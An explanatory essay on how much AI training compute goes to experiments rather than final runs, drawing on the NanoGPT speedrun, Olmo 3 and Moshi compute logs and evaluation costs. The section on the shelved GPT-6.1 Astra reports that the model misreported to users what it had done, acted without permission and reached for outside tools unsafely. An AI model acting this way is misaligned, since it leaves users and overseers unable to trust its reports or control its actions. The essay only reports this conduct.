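Better recipes can still make the final run much smaller. The clearest public record of this is the NanoGPT speedrun, or modded-nanogpt. Contestants compete to train a model the size of the smallest GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, to a loss of 3.28 in the least time on eight H100s. The loss is measured on text from FineWeb, a public collection of web pages.

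The contest started from a version that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy wrote in 2024, which took 45 minutes. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* describes the middle of the contest, when the record stayed near three minutes for half a year and then began to fall again. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, counted 77 records by 36 contributors up to March 2026. The latest time in the table is from *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research*, in which the AI company Recursive reports that its automated research system cut the record from 79.7 to 77.5 seconds.

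| Date | Time to reach the target | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 45 minutes | 6.0 |
| January 2025 | about 3 minutes | 0.40 |
| Autumn 2025 | 2 minutes 20 seconds | 0.31 |
| March 2026 | 1 minute 26 seconds | 0.19 |
| June 2026 | 77.5 seconds | 0.17 |

The final run now takes about one thirty-fifth of the GPU time that it took at the start, for a model of about the same size and the same loss. Most of the saving comes from doing less arithmetic. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* attributes only a factor of about 1.1 to anything else, such as faster software. Those figures rest on FLOP counts that AI models estimated from the records, but a simple check also suggests that most of the saving is in arithmetic. Even if the first run reached only 15% of the chips' peak speed, the low end of the range that Denain and Wu assume for pretraining, perfect utilisation would have made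 it less than seven times faster. That leaves at least a fivefold saving, which is hard to explain except by fewer or simpler operations.

METR, with help from Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, also sorted the records by where the ideas came from. Techniques that contestants took directly from papers or software libraries made the run 6.7 times faster, techniques they adapted made it another 3 times faster, and ideas invented for the contest made it another 1.6 times faster. Most of the saving therefore came from finding out which existing ideas worked in this setting. One contestant got a 30% speedup mainly by switching to a newly released library for the attention calculation.

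The code that set the record is public, so anyone can know almost exactly how the recipe will perform without running an experiment. But anyone who wants the model still has to run eight H100s for 77.5 seconds.

### The search behind a record

The contest results don't show how much compute went into finding these recipes. METR points out that the record table omits failed attempts, and that the teams that set the four records credited partly to AI agents didn't publish how much compute the agents used.

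A separate track of the same contest measures training steps instead of time and lets contestants change only the optimiser, the starting weights and related settings. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes two coding agents that worked on this track for two weeks. They did about 10,000 runs and used about 14,000 chip-hours on H200s, a newer Nvidia chip. Their best recipe needed 2,930 steps, compared with 2,990 for the best human entry at the time, and relied heavily on ideas from human contestants.

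That is a saving of 2% on a run that takes perhaps 1.4 GPU-hours, judging by the average of the 10,000 runs. Someone would have to train this little model about half a million times to save as much compute as the search used. The same 2% on a run the size of Olmo 3 32B's would save about 20,000 GPU-hours, more than the search used, though it is uncertain whether the saving would carry over. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* reports that Keller Jordan, who founded the contest, doesn't expect some of the tricks to work at larger scale. But Muon, the optimiser on which Kimi K2's MuonClip is based, came out of the contest and did work at larger scale.

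Prime Intellect later repeated the exercise with 18 models and no internet access. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 cut the number of steps from 3,290 to 2,726 after nearly nine days on eight H200s, while the best human claim was 2,600. None of the models found a fundamentally new method. The techniques that worked resembled ones already in the literature, so a developer that knew which of them to combine could have skipped those nine days.

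### Larger models and cheaper recipes

The same thing happens outside the contest, though the evidence is rougher. Karpathy, in a post that Willison (2026) quotes, says that training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019 and that he can now beat its score for about $73. The cost fell by a factor of nearly 600. Going by the prices in *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, cheaper hardware probably explains about a factor of ten, which leaves a factor of about 60 for better recipes and use of the chips.

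Part of the saving came from the training text. Karpathy's 2024 reproduction of the largest GPT-2 needed fewer than 30 billion tokens, against an estimated 100 billion for the original. The original run seems to have gone over a smaller body of text about ten times, so the developers might have saved much of that compute if they had known to use more varied text and repeat it less.

For large language models in general, the Epoch AI essay estimates that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls about tenfold a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50 times. Its author calls the evidence shoddy, partly because companies rarely publish their training compute. Even at the low end of the range, repeating a final run a year later with the latest recipe would take half the compute. Developers usually use this saving to train a better model instead of doing a smaller run, so training runs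 haven't generally been getting smaller.

GPT-5 is an exception. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI could make GPT-5's final training run smaller than GPT-4.5's because it had found a better way to use post-training. Until about September 2024, most language models used around 100 times more compute for pretraining than for post-training. Then researchers developed the reinforcement learning methods behind reasoning models. Epoch AI estimates that developers using these methods can cut pretraining compute roughly tenfold without losing performance. In its example, a developer that would have spent $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training can get the same performance by spending $20 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training.

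The knowledge that made this saving possible came from experiments. Epoch AI says that scaling up this kind of post-training needs a lot of testing, especially on larger models, and suggests that OpenAI used a smaller model because it lacked the time and compute to do that testing on one the size of GPT-4.5. Epoch AI also estimates that OpenAI's total R&D compute spending rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. If OpenAI was searching for a recipe that needed less compute, we would expect it to use more compute for experiments and less for the final run, but outsiders can't see how the $9 billion was divided.

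Epoch AI expected the effect to be temporary because one estimate has post-training compute growing about tenfold every four months. At that rate, the $2 million of post-training in the illustration would become $20 million after four months, as much as the reduced pretraining, and $200 million after eight, as much as the original pretraining.

### Starting from earlier weights

Some training runs are small because the developer starts from weights it has already trained. Olmo 3 Think 32B and Olmo 3 Instruct 32B share one base model, so the team pretrained only once. After releasing the first Think model, the team continued its best reinforcement learning run for another 21 days on 224 GPUs to produce Olmo 3.1 Think 32B. This used about 113,000 GPU-hours, roughly a tenth of the pretraining compute. Counting only the compute used after the first release would understate the compute needed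 to build Olmo 3.1 by about a factor of ten.

If a developer lost all its weights files but forgot nothing, it would lose the savings from reusing weights and keep the savings from knowledge. A speedrun contestant would lose nothing important, because the record recipe starts from random weights and takes 77.5 seconds each time. The Olmo team would have to repeat a million GPU-hours of pretraining before it could redo the last 21 days. A developer that kept the files but forgot why it made them that way could still continue training the old model, but it would need a new search to train its next model from scratch.

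The two savings can also conflict. Weights fit the design they were trained for, so a developer that discovers a better design with a different number of layers usually can't use the old weights directly. It has to choose between continuing to train the worse design and doing a full training run of the better one, which uses more compute and delays the successor.

Distillation lies between the two but is mostly a form of reuse, since a developer that lost the teacher model and its outputs would have to train another teacher before distilling again. Epoch AI's essay on software progress describes a limit consistent with this. If the largest run so far used 10^25 FLOP, distillation can produce a model of similar capability with less compute, but unlike better recipes, it can't turn another 10^25 FLOP into a more capable model.

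Reuse of larger models' compute, rather than knowledge, probably explains some but not all of the estimated tenfold annual improvement. Estimates usually leave out the compute used to train the teacher model, so every distilled model makes progress look faster than it would with the teacher included. Synthetic data from a larger model has the same effect. The essay attributes much of the recent progress to better data, including data of this kind, but it also notes that some studies tried to exclude distilled models and synthetic data and still found very fast improvement.

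GPT-5's compute saving may come partly from better methods and partly from GPT-4.5's outputs. Epoch AI raises the possibility that developers use a large model to generate training data for a smaller one. OpenAI hasn't published enough to show whether GPT-5 benefited from GPT-4.5 in this way. A rival that learned everything OpenAI knew about post-training could copy the saving from better methods. To copy any saving from GPT-4.5's outputs, it would need access to GPT-4.5 or a comparable model, or enough compute to train one.

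## Tuning, testing and failed runs

No company has built a large language model without tuning and testing it along the way. A developer can't avoid this work if it doesn't know how its runs will turn out, but a NanoGPT speedrun contestant who copies the record recipe needs only the training run.

Many of these activities include some work that a developer with perfect foresight would still have to do. The table applies the test to each one.

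| Activity | What a developer with perfect foresight would do | Kind of compute |
|---|---|---|
| Training under several settings and keeping one | Only the run it keeps | Information gathering, except the kept run |
| Training under two settings and merging the results | Both runs | Construction |
| Trying out reward designs | Only the run with the best design | Information gathering, except the kept run |
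| Rollouts that the successor learns from | Generate them, apart from those that teach nothing | Mostly construction |
| Synthetic data that the successor learns from | Generate them | Construction |
| Synthetic data that only test a data recipe | Skip them | Information gathering |
| Tests that guide the developer | Skip them | Information gathering |
| Tests that give evidence to outsiders | Run them, unless the outsiders trust the forecast | Needed, but produces no weights |
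| Runs that fail because of a bad setting or a bug | Skip them | Information gathering |
| Work lost to hardware faults | Avoid most of it, but only by foreseeing the fault itself | Overhead of whichever run it interrupts |
| Chips idle during a run | Mostly leave them idle | Overhead of that run |
| Training a model that nobody will use | Skip it, unless the weights or outputs have another use | Information gathering in hindsight |

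### Tuning

A developer tunes a model by training it under several hyperparameter settings and keeping the one that works best. If it tries k settings on the full-size model, each run uses compute c, and it keeps one of the finished models, the total divides like this:

total = k × c, construction = c, information gathering = (k − 1) × c

With five settings, 80% of the compute goes into the search. Tuning on smaller models takes much less compute, but all of it goes to gathering information, because none of the smaller models' weights go into the successor.

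Good judgement can shorten the search. In Lourie and colleagues' experiments, 7.9% of settings were good at 4 million parameters and 28.1% at 134 million. A developer picking settings at random would therefore need about 28 trials at the smaller size, and 7 at the larger, for a 90% chance of finding a good one. If it knew enough to narrow the range until half the settings were good, it would need 4 trials.

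Sometimes the developer keeps more than one of the runs. In supervised fine-tuning, the Olmo team trained its 32B model twice on worked examples of reasoning, at learning rates of 0.00005 and 0.00008. Each run used about 22 billion tokens and took about 9,000 GPU-hours. The team merged the two models, so both runs are construction, although they look like an ordinary comparison of two settings in the log that Morrison and colleagues published.

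A developer can also tune during the final run. It might start four copies with different settings, stop three a quarter of the way through and finish the best one. This uses 4 × 0.25 + 0.75 = 1.75 times the compute of a single run. A developer that already knew the best setting would save the 0.75 used by the three stopped copies. The first quarter of the winning run is construction, even though it also helped to identify the best setting, because the successor's weights depend on it.

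A developer can apply the same rule to any set of runs by tracing the successor's weights back to their random starting values. Every update on that path counts as construction, and updates on abandoned branches count as information gathering.

### Rollouts and rewards

Reinforcement learning does both jobs in a single step. The answers that the model writes to a prompt explore, since nobody knows beforehand which will succeed, and they are also what the model learns from. In a common version of the method, the change in the weights for one prompt is proportional to

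(1 ÷ N) × Σ (score − average score) × g

The sum runs over all N answers. For each answer, g is the change to the weights that would make that answer more likely. Calculating g requires the full text of the answer, which a forecast of the score doesn't provide. The developer therefore still has to generate rollouts, which take most of the energy in this kind of training.

When training weights each answer by the difference between its score and the average score for that prompt, the model learns nothing from a prompt whose answers all get the same score. Suppose the model writes eight answers and gets each one right with probability p. The chance that all eight get the same score is p^8 + (1 − p)^8, which is less than 1% when p is 0.5 but 43% when p is 0.9 and 66% when p is 0.95. A developer that knew these probabilities in advance would drop the easy prompts and save the compute spent on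 them.

A developer that could foresee the score of every single answer would save much more compute. If the model solves a problem once in 20 attempts, the developer could generate only the attempt that succeeds. The model can learn from right answers alone, although comparing them with wrong ones usually makes the updates less noisy. Such a forecast would have to distinguish between attempts that differ only in their random seed, and researchers have not tested forecasts nearly that detailed. Forecasting average pass rates is much more plausible.

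Developers also search over reward designs. A team that wants shorter answers might subtract points for length, train the model with a weak, a medium and a strong penalty, and keep the version it likes best. Each of the other two runs generates as many rollouts as the chosen one, but a developer that knew the right penalty in advance would skip them.

### Synthetic data

Compute used to generate synthetic data counts as construction when the successor model trains on that data. If a developer generates a sample to see whether a data recipe helps, trains a small model on it and discards both, all of that compute counts as information gathering.

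The Olmo team spent 4.9 million GPU-hours on synthetic data, probably on a mixture of construction and measurement. According to Morrison and colleagues, the hours went to producing data for supervised fine-tuning and preference training, and to filtering prompts for reinforcement learning. To filter the prompts, the team had its model attempt them and discarded those it passed too often to learn much from. A correct forecast of the pass rates could have replaced these attempts. Morrison and colleagues don't say how the hours were divided, so 4.9 million is an upper limit on the hours spent on construction.

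### Tests for the developer

A developer with perfect foresight would not need any of the tests that guide its decisions. The compute saved would depend on the size of the model and how often the developer tests it.

Tests have become more expensive as benchmarks have moved from single questions to tasks that a model works through as an agent, in many steps. *EarthVerse* (2026), a benchmark for Earth science agents, cost $3,272 to run on Claude Fable 5 at list prices and $2,502 on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. *EarlyEval* (2026) reports several hundred dollars for one pass of a leading model through SWE-bench Verified, a set of software-repair tasks, and more than $2,200 for the most expensive model on a version with images. A development cycle can include dozens of such passes.

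Larger comparisons cost tens of thousands of dollars. Running nine models once through nine benchmarks for the Holistic Agent Leaderboard cost about $40,000, according to Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026). Doing every run eight times, to measure how reliable the models are, would cost about $320,000, or roughly $36,000 per model. The per-model cost is less than 0.1% of the $50 million to $100 million that Hugging Face gives as the cost of training a leading model. A developer's own costs are probably lower, because list prices usually include the seller's margin.

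Frequent testing can change this comparison. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) argues in *More compute, more capability* that evaluators often stop agents too soon. Only agents with 10 million tokens or more solved about 8% of its narrow cybersecurity tasks, and some of those tasks took up to 50 million. At 64 billion operations per token, a 32B model would use about 3.2 × 10^21 FLOP on a thousand tasks of 50 million tokens each, which is only 0.3% of the compute used to pretrain Olmo 3 32B. Running every task eight times at each of ten checkpoints would raise that to about 24%.

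For small models, tests can take more compute than training. The research group EleutherAI published 154 checkpoints for each of its 16 Pythia models, and Hugging Face quotes an estimate that evaluating this many checkpoints may take more compute than pretraining. Some benchmarks consist of training runs. Testing a model design on The Well, a collection of physics simulations, means training it with five learning rates on each of 16 datasets. This takes 80 runs of 12 hours each, or 960 GPU-hours, while producing one model takes a single run.

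Developers already use forecasts to shorten tests. *EarlyEval* describes software that predicts during a task whether the agent will succeed and stops the attempt once the prediction is confident enough. Benchmarks made up of single questions can be shortened much further. According to Hugging Face, researchers cut one from 14,000 questions to 100 with an error of about 2%, and in general 100 to 200 times less compute can give nearly the same ranking of models. The best equivalent for agent benchmarks cuts compute by a factor of 2 to 3.5.

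### Tests for other people

Regulators, auditors and customers who ask for test results usually want a reason to believe the developer. A forecast may not convince them even if the developer trusts it completely, especially since the developer has a reason to report good news. A developer with perfect foresight would therefore still have to run these tests, but they don't produce weights, so they don't fit well under either compute for experiments or compute for training.

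The clearest legal requirement to test models is in Article 55 of the EU's AI Act, which covers general-purpose models "with systemic risk", meaning the most capable ones, whose failures or misuse could do large-scale harm. Providers must evaluate these models with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, which includes "conducting and documenting adversarial testing of the model", that is, deliberate attempts to make it misbehave. They must also assess and reduce possible systemic risks at EU level. The law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces the text in *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*. These duties apply from 2 August 2025, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*.

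A provider that already knew every result would probably still have to do the tests, since the duty is to perform and document them. The later paragraphs of Article 55, which the German data protection firm DATUREX reproduces, let a provider show that it complies by following an approved code of practice until a European standard exists. A provider that follows neither a code nor a standard has to show "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission assesses. Forecasts could form part of that case, but the provider would still have to evaluate the model.

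The wording above comes from the 2024 Act, which the EU amended in July 2026. The opening recitals of the amending *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attribute the changes mainly to delays in the rules for high-risk AI systems, burdens on smaller companies and the need to ban sexual images made without consent.

The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) comes closer to allowing a prediction in place of a test. It makes evaluations part of a model's whole life, from development onwards. Companies that sign it are expected to use state-of-the-art methods in many cases, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out systemic risk. An extremely reliable forecast might meet that condition, but no forecast available today is nearly reliable enough.

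Signatories must also have independent outside evaluators test their models. The article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* on Kris Yotam's wiki lists two exemptions, one for companies that can't find a qualified evaluator and one for models "similarly safe" to a model already shown to comply. The second exemption relies on a prediction that similar models will behave alike. The company still has to run some tests to show the similarity, which depends partly on comparable benchmark scores.

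An auditor could also check forecasts by sampling them. Suppose a developer submits forecasts for 200 tests, 20 of which are wrong, and the auditor runs 20 of the tests at random. The chance of finding at least one wrong forecast is about 89%, for a tenth of the compute needed to run them all. If only two forecasts are wrong, the chance falls to 19%. Sampling therefore works fairly well when a forecaster is often wrong or a developer often lies, but it is poor at catching a rare and dangerous exception, the case that worries regulators most.

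Some evaluators already want to replace part of their testing with forecasts. AISI found that when it raised the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task, the newest models could do cyber tasks that would take a skilled person roughly 14 hours, up from roughly 2. Because such large budgets are expensive, AISI is developing ways to estimate the results from smaller runs. If those estimates prove reliable, evaluators could also accept them from developers, provided they could check the smaller runs.

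### Crashes, faults and idle chips

Failed runs usually count as information gathering. A learning rate that is too high, or a bug in the code, can make the loss suddenly shoot up, and the run has to stop. A developer that foresaw the failure would change the setting or fix the bug first, and would lose nothing by skipping the failed run. Morrison and colleagues include failed runs in development compute but don't list them separately.

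Hardware faults are different because they have little to do with the recipe. A run on thousands of chips stops when one of them breaks, and the developer restarts it from the last saved checkpoint, repeating whatever work came after that. If the developer saves every T hours, each save takes s hours, each restart takes r hours and faults come every M hours on average, the fraction of time lost is roughly

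s ÷ T + T ÷ (2M) + r ÷ M

The first term is the time spent saving, the second is the time spent repeating lost work (on average, half the gap between saves), and the third is the time spent restarting. Saving more often raises the first term and lowers the second. The best gap between saves is T = √(2 × s × M).

For instance, suppose a fault comes every 12 hours, a save takes 3 minutes and a restart takes 10 minutes. The developer should save about every 66 minutes, and it loses about 10.5% of its time. If it could foresee each fault, it would save just before the fault and lose only the 13 minutes of saving and restarting, about 1.8%. Better judgement about machine learning wouldn't help predict which chip is about to break, so an AI system that predicted every experiment correctly but couldn't predict faults would still lose 10.5% of the time on its final training run. The developer could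 reduce this loss with more reliable chips or faster saving.

Idle chips raise a similar problem. A count in GPU-hours includes their waiting time as construction, while a count in FLOP leaves it out because idle chips do no arithmetic. For the 32B reasoning model, Morrison and colleagues list 27,400 GPU-hours on the chips that updated the weights during reinforcement learning. Those chips spent about three-quarters of their time waiting for rollouts, so roughly 20,500 of the hours were idle, or about a fifth of all the GPU-hours in the model's preference training and reinforcement learning.

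Knowing the final scores wouldn't have shortened the wait. Knowing how long each answer would be might have helped a little, because a few very long answers held up the rest, and the team could have grouped answers of similar length. Morrison and colleagues say that more chips for writing answers wouldn't have fully solved the problem. Perfect foresight would, however, eliminate the idle time between experiments, because the experiments wouldn't be needed.

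### The case of GPT-6.1 Astra

A company can also finish a model and then decide not to release it. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, weeks after GPT-6 Astra. On 28 September it confirmed that it had dropped the release, without giving a new date, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI abandonează GPT-6.1 Astra înainte de lansare*, which relays a Reuters report. Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, attributes the decision to the model's failure to meet OpenAI's safety standards.

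GPT-6.1 Astra was better than earlier models at writing and at finishing demanding tasks without help, but it did worse than GPT-6 Astra on tests of alignment, which measure how far a model does what people want. The Greek news site Reporter.gr, citing the *Wall Street Journal* in *Η OpenAI ακυρώνει την κυκλοφορία νέου μοντέλου τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, reports that the model wasn't always honest with users about what it had and hadn't done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes tried to use outside tools and services even when that might have been unsafe.

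OpenAI trained GPT-6.1 Astra to produce a model for release, so by purpose the run was construction. But OpenAI learned the test results only after it had used the compute. A company that had known them in advance wouldn't have done the run in that form, so by the foresight test the run was information gathering. The second classification is the useful one for working out what foresight could save.

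How much compute foresight would have saved depends on how OpenAI made the model and what it does with the weights. If GPT-6.1 Astra was a further round of post-training on GPT-6 Astra, as the version number suggests, then only that round was avoidable. For comparison, the extra reinforcement learning that produced Olmo 3.1 Think used about a tenth as much compute as pretraining. If OpenAI pretrained a new base model and now continues training from it, the pretraining still counts as construction, but of a later model. If it abandons the base model as well, foresight would have saved nearly all the compute.

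Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the *Journal* that there is a trade-off between keeping a model within its limits and stopping it from being lazy when it meets an obstacle. GPT-6.1 Astra became less lazy but got worse at staying within its limits. To predict this, a forecaster would have needed to foresee how a gain on one measure would affect another, as well as having a general sense that the recipe was good. The forecasting experiments described earlier asked models to predict only a single score, such as a classifier's accuracy.

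OpenAI might have saved some of the compute without a forecast by running the same alignment tests on earlier checkpoints. That would have worked only if the problems appeared gradually, and outsiders can't tell whether they did. The final tests were still worth running because the result changed what OpenAI did.

Outside estimates of how companies divide their compute can miss models that were dropped without being announced. When Epoch AI estimated the compute for OpenAI's final training runs in 2024, it counted only released or announced models, so the compute for any unannounced model that OpenAI dropped would have counted as research.

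A shelved model can still be useful inside the company. It might write training data for its successor, in which case some of the compute spent on it counts as construction. The company may also still have legal duties for a model it doesn't release. The European Commission says in its FAQ that the AI Act's rules can apply to a model used only in internal processes, if those processes are essential to a product or service for others or affect people's rights in the EU.

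## Compute logs from Olmo 3 and Moshi

Outsiders can only estimate how OpenAI divides its compute, but researchers have studied the records of two open projects, Olmo 3 and Moshi. Moshi is a 7B model from the French research lab Kyutai that holds spoken conversations in real time. Morrison and colleagues counted the compute for Olmo 3, and López-Rauhut, Landrieu and colleagues (2026) did the same for Moshi in *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research*.

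Both groups wanted to measure the electricity, carbon and water used to build a model. They counted GPU-hours and tonnes of carbon dioxide, and separated final training runs from other work. The development share is the fraction of R&D compute spent outside final runs, which isn't the same as the share that foresight could save.

### Early estimates

BLOOM is a 176B multilingual language model that the BigScience workshop, a large research collaboration, trained in 2022 on a French public supercomputer. *BLOOM* (2022) estimates that the final run produced about 37% of the project's carbon emissions, so the whole project emitted about 2.7 times as much as the final run. The rest came from intermediate training runs, evaluation and other processes.

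Another BLOOM comparison covers only the final training run. Luccioni, Viguier and Ligozat (2022), in *Estimating the Carbon Footprint of BLOOM, a 176B Parameter Language Model*, give 24.7 tonnes of carbon dioxide for the electricity used by the run's computation, and 50.5 tonnes for everything from making the equipment onwards. The difference is easy to misread as emissions from experiments.

In *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) wanted to estimate the full cost of GPT-3, GPT-4, Google's Gemini Ultra and Meta's OPT-175B. They needed a factor to convert the compute of a final run into that of a whole project, but had little evidence for one. Training smaller versions of GPT-3 had added at least 14% to the compute of the largest one. The OPT developers put their total cost at roughly twice that of their largest run. One estimate for all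 of Meta's AI infrastructure was that experiments used half as much compute as training, with some tuning and retraining counted as training.

From this, Cottier and colleagues chose a multiplier between 1.2 and 4, with a median of 2.2. The upper end reflects their guess that a developer might need several large experiments before its final run. A multiplier of m means a development share of 1 − 1/m, so their range for that share is 17% to 75%, with a median of 55%.

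The first detailed logs came from an older generation of Olmo models, with up to 13 billion active weights. Morrison, Na and colleagues (2025) found in *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models* that development emitted 159 tonnes of carbon dioxide and final training 312 tonnes, a development share of 34%, or a multiplier of about 1.5. Development's share of GPU-hours was higher, at about 41% (680,000 of 1.65 million). Both shares were well below BLOOM's 63% three years earlier, so these early figures don't show a steady rise.

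### Olmo 3, stage by stage

Olmo 3 is outside the range that Cottier and colleagues thought likely. The final runs for its 7B and 32B models took a combined 1.49 million GPU-hours, and development took 6.85 million, so the development share is 82.2% and the multiplier is 5.6. Development here includes hyperparameter searches, failed runs, ablations and experiments with mixtures of training data, but not the 4.9 million hours of synthetic data generation.

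Morrison and colleagues also measured the GPUs' power draw several times a second. They multiplied it by 1.74 to account for the rest of the servers and the network, and by 1.2 for cooling and other losses in the data centre. Development took 80.9% of GPU energy, slightly less than its share of GPU-hours, so the experiments drew about 8% less power per GPU than the final runs. Power draw doesn't show how much useful arithmetic the experiments did, since a chip can draw a lot of power while running inefficient code.

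The development share varied a lot between stages. The last column divides the compute for development by the compute for the final runs.

| Stage | Final runs (GPU-hours) | Development (GPU-hours) | Development share | Development ÷ final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 1,285,000 | 2,790,000 | 68.5% | 2.2 |
| Midtraining and data mixing | 62,000 | 2,419,000 | 97.5% | 39 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 21,000 | 278,000 | 92.9% | 13 |
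| Preference training | 1,900 | 65,000 | 97.1% | 34 |
| Reinforcement learning: updating weights | 36,000 | 467,000 | 92.9% | 13 |
| Reinforcement learning: generating rollouts | 80,000 | 830,000 | 91.3% | 10 |
| All stages | 1,485,000 | 6,850,000 | 82.2% | 4.6 |

A high development share doesn't always mean a lot of compute. Preference training has one of the highest shares but accounts for only 1% of all development hours. Pretraining has the lowest share but used the most hours, because its final runs were so large.

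Midtraining surprisingly used more than a third of all development compute, even though its final run was quite small. The final midtraining run of the 7B model took about 4,850 GPU-hours, and the trials used enough GPU-hours for about 500 such runs. The pretraining experiments used only enough compute for about 12 full pretraining runs of the 7B model. A team can run hundreds of trials when each one is small, and the Olmo team evidently thought the choice of data at this stage was worth that many.

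Reinforcement learning uses a lot of compute for a different reason, because every trial has to generate its own rollouts. It took about 1.4 million GPU-hours, or 17% of the total excluding data generation, and nearly two-thirds of those hours were spent generating rollouts. For the 32B reasoning model, generating rollouts used 87% of the energy in the stages after the shared base model. It also took about eight times as long as the training step that used the rollouts, even after engineers had made it much more efficient. Handling rollouts of different lengths in one continuous stream, for example, saved an estimated 54%. Post-training the reasoning model used 17 times as much energy as post-training the Instruct model.

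### Why the share rose

Morrison and colleagues attribute the rise to the growing number of stages. They argue that a model that needs only pretraining goes through one major cycle of experiments, whereas Olmo 3 went through at least six, because each added stage has its own settings, data and design choices. They expect the share to keep rising as developers add stages, and they think automated research tools that try out training recipes could increase it further.

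They compare Olmo 3's 82% with about 50% in their 2025 study. But the 2025 figure measures development against *final training*, which makes development about a third of the total. Development's share therefore rose more steeply than they describe, from 34% to 81% of emissions, or from 41% to 82% of GPU-hours.

The 2025 study also counts six unreleased models among its final runs, although the team trained them for internal experiments. By the foresight test, those runs served to gather information. Counting them as development raises development's share of the energy from about a third to about 40%, which narrows the gap slightly.

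Additional training stages can explain only part of the remaining gap. If the Olmo team had stopped after pretraining, its development share would already have been 68.5%, compared with 41% for the older models. Pretraining accounts for about 27 percentage points of the gap, and the later stages added about 14.

One likely reason for Olmo 3's higher development share is that its experiments served fewer final runs. The 2025 study's development compute supported 13 final runs, while Olmo 3's supported two base models. If a team trains more models after the same experiments, its development share falls. The Olmo team may also have searched harder for a good pretraining recipe, since its development compute for pretraining alone was four times the earlier study's total for development.

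### Moshi

López-Rauhut and colleagues are academics who worked from logs that Kyutai gave them. Kyutai built Moshi over nine months from four parts:

- Helium, an ordinary text model that supplied the starting weights
- Mimi, a tokenizer that turns sound into tokens and back again
- a data generator, which turned written conversations into speech for training
- the main model, which holds the conversation

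The Moshi logs cover 3,534 training runs for everything except Helium, for which Kyutai gave only the total compute and the compute of the final run. López-Rauhut and colleagues calculated GPU-hours by multiplying the length of each run by the number of GPUs it used. Their total for the project is 3.26 million GPU-hours, all on H100s. They left out some extra machines that Kyutai rented for three months, because they had no details of that work. They also had no power measurements, so they based their energy figures, but not the GPU-hours, on Kyutai's estimate that its GPUs were about 95% busy.

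Final training took less than 4% of the compute, so the multiplier is more than 25.

| Kind of work | Share of compute |
|---|---|
| Design and tuning, including ideas that Kyutai dropped | 71% |
| Ablations and safety analyses | 11% |
| Failed runs | 10% |
| Debugging | 3.9% |
| Final training | under 4% |

Of the logged runs, 1,472 (42%) failed, but Kyutai stopped most of these quickly, and they used only about 220 GPU-hours each on average. The 80 runs for ablations and safety analyses used about 4,500 GPU-hours each, and together they took about three times as much compute as final training. Kyutai did most of them after it had trained the final model.

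About 13% of Kyutai's runs, those above roughly one GPU-month (730 GPU-hours), used 89% of the compute. The 19 largest runs, each more than three GPU-years, used 30%. These 19 runs averaged about 44,000 GPU-hours, about the same as the final pretraining run of the main model, so Kyutai was running experiments at full size.

López-Rauhut and colleagues attribute this to the lack of earlier research on models that take in speech and answer in speech. Developers of text models can use published scaling laws, which describe how performance changes with size, to learn about a large model from small ones. Developers of speech-to-speech models had nothing comparable, so they had to do more of their work on large models.

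Even a forecaster that was always right would have saved at most 11% of the logged compute if it could replace only runs that used less than a GPU-month. At Kyutai, runs that used less than a GPU-day made up 42% of the log but used a negligible amount of compute. It would have been more useful to predict the results of a few hundred large runs, but the forecasting experiments described earlier tested much smaller ones.

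### Familiar parts and new ones

Moshi's parts differ in how much of their compute went to the final run.

| Part of Moshi | Final run's share of the part's compute |
|---|---|
| Helium, the text model | 15.5% |
| Data generator, post-training | 10.6% |
| Data generator, fine-tuning | 8.2% |
| Main model, pretraining | 3.9% |
| Main model, fine-tuning | 2.0% |
| Main model, post-training | 0.9% |
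| Mimi, the tokenizer | 0.9% |

López-Rauhut and colleagues think novelty explains most of the difference. Helium was a fairly standard language model, and Kyutai could rely on years of published work, so Helium used only about 6.5 times the compute of its final run. For the main model, the figure was about 40 times. A quarter of the project's compute went to early experiments with designs that might not have worked.

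The data generator supports this explanation. It is a variant of the main model with slightly different training, so Kyutai could reuse what it had already worked out for the main model. The final run took 0.9% of the compute in the main model's post-training, the stage that taught it when to speak and when to listen, compared with 10.6% in the data generator's post-training.

The tokenizer doesn't fit as well. López-Rauhut and colleagues class it with Helium as a more standard part that needed no exploration, yet its final run took only 0.9% of its compute. This is probably because tokenizer runs were small enough for Kyutai to do a great many of them. Similarly, preference training was not new when the Olmo team used it for Olmo 3, but its final runs took less than 3% of the compute for that stage.

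So a low final share can mean that nobody knew how to do something, or that trying it again took very little compute.

Experience probably matters as well. The development share was about 85% for pretraining Helium and 68.5% for pretraining Olmo 3. A newly founded lab built Helium, whereas the Olmo team had already built several generations of text models.

### What foresight would remove

Neither the Olmo 3 account nor the Moshi account sorts its compute by whether a developer with perfect foresight would still have needed it, but both give enough detail to attempt a rough sorting.

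For Olmo 3, the main correction is to count the synthetic data as construction. The team generated the data on AMD MI250X chips, so the hours can't simply be added to the total. Each chip contains two processors, which Morrison and colleagues count separately, and each processor drew about 200 watts, compared with about 600 for an H100.

Emissions give a common unit. Morrison and colleagues used the same overheads and the same carbon intensity for both kinds of chip, so their tonnes are in proportion to electricity:

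4.87 million hours × 0.2 kW × 1.74 × 1.2 × 0.332 kg per kWh ≈ 675 tonnes

Final training emitted 647 tonnes and development 2,757, which brings the total to 4,079 tonnes without the emissions from making the hardware. If all the data generation was construction, the development share falls from 81% to

2,757 ÷ 4,079 ≈ 68%

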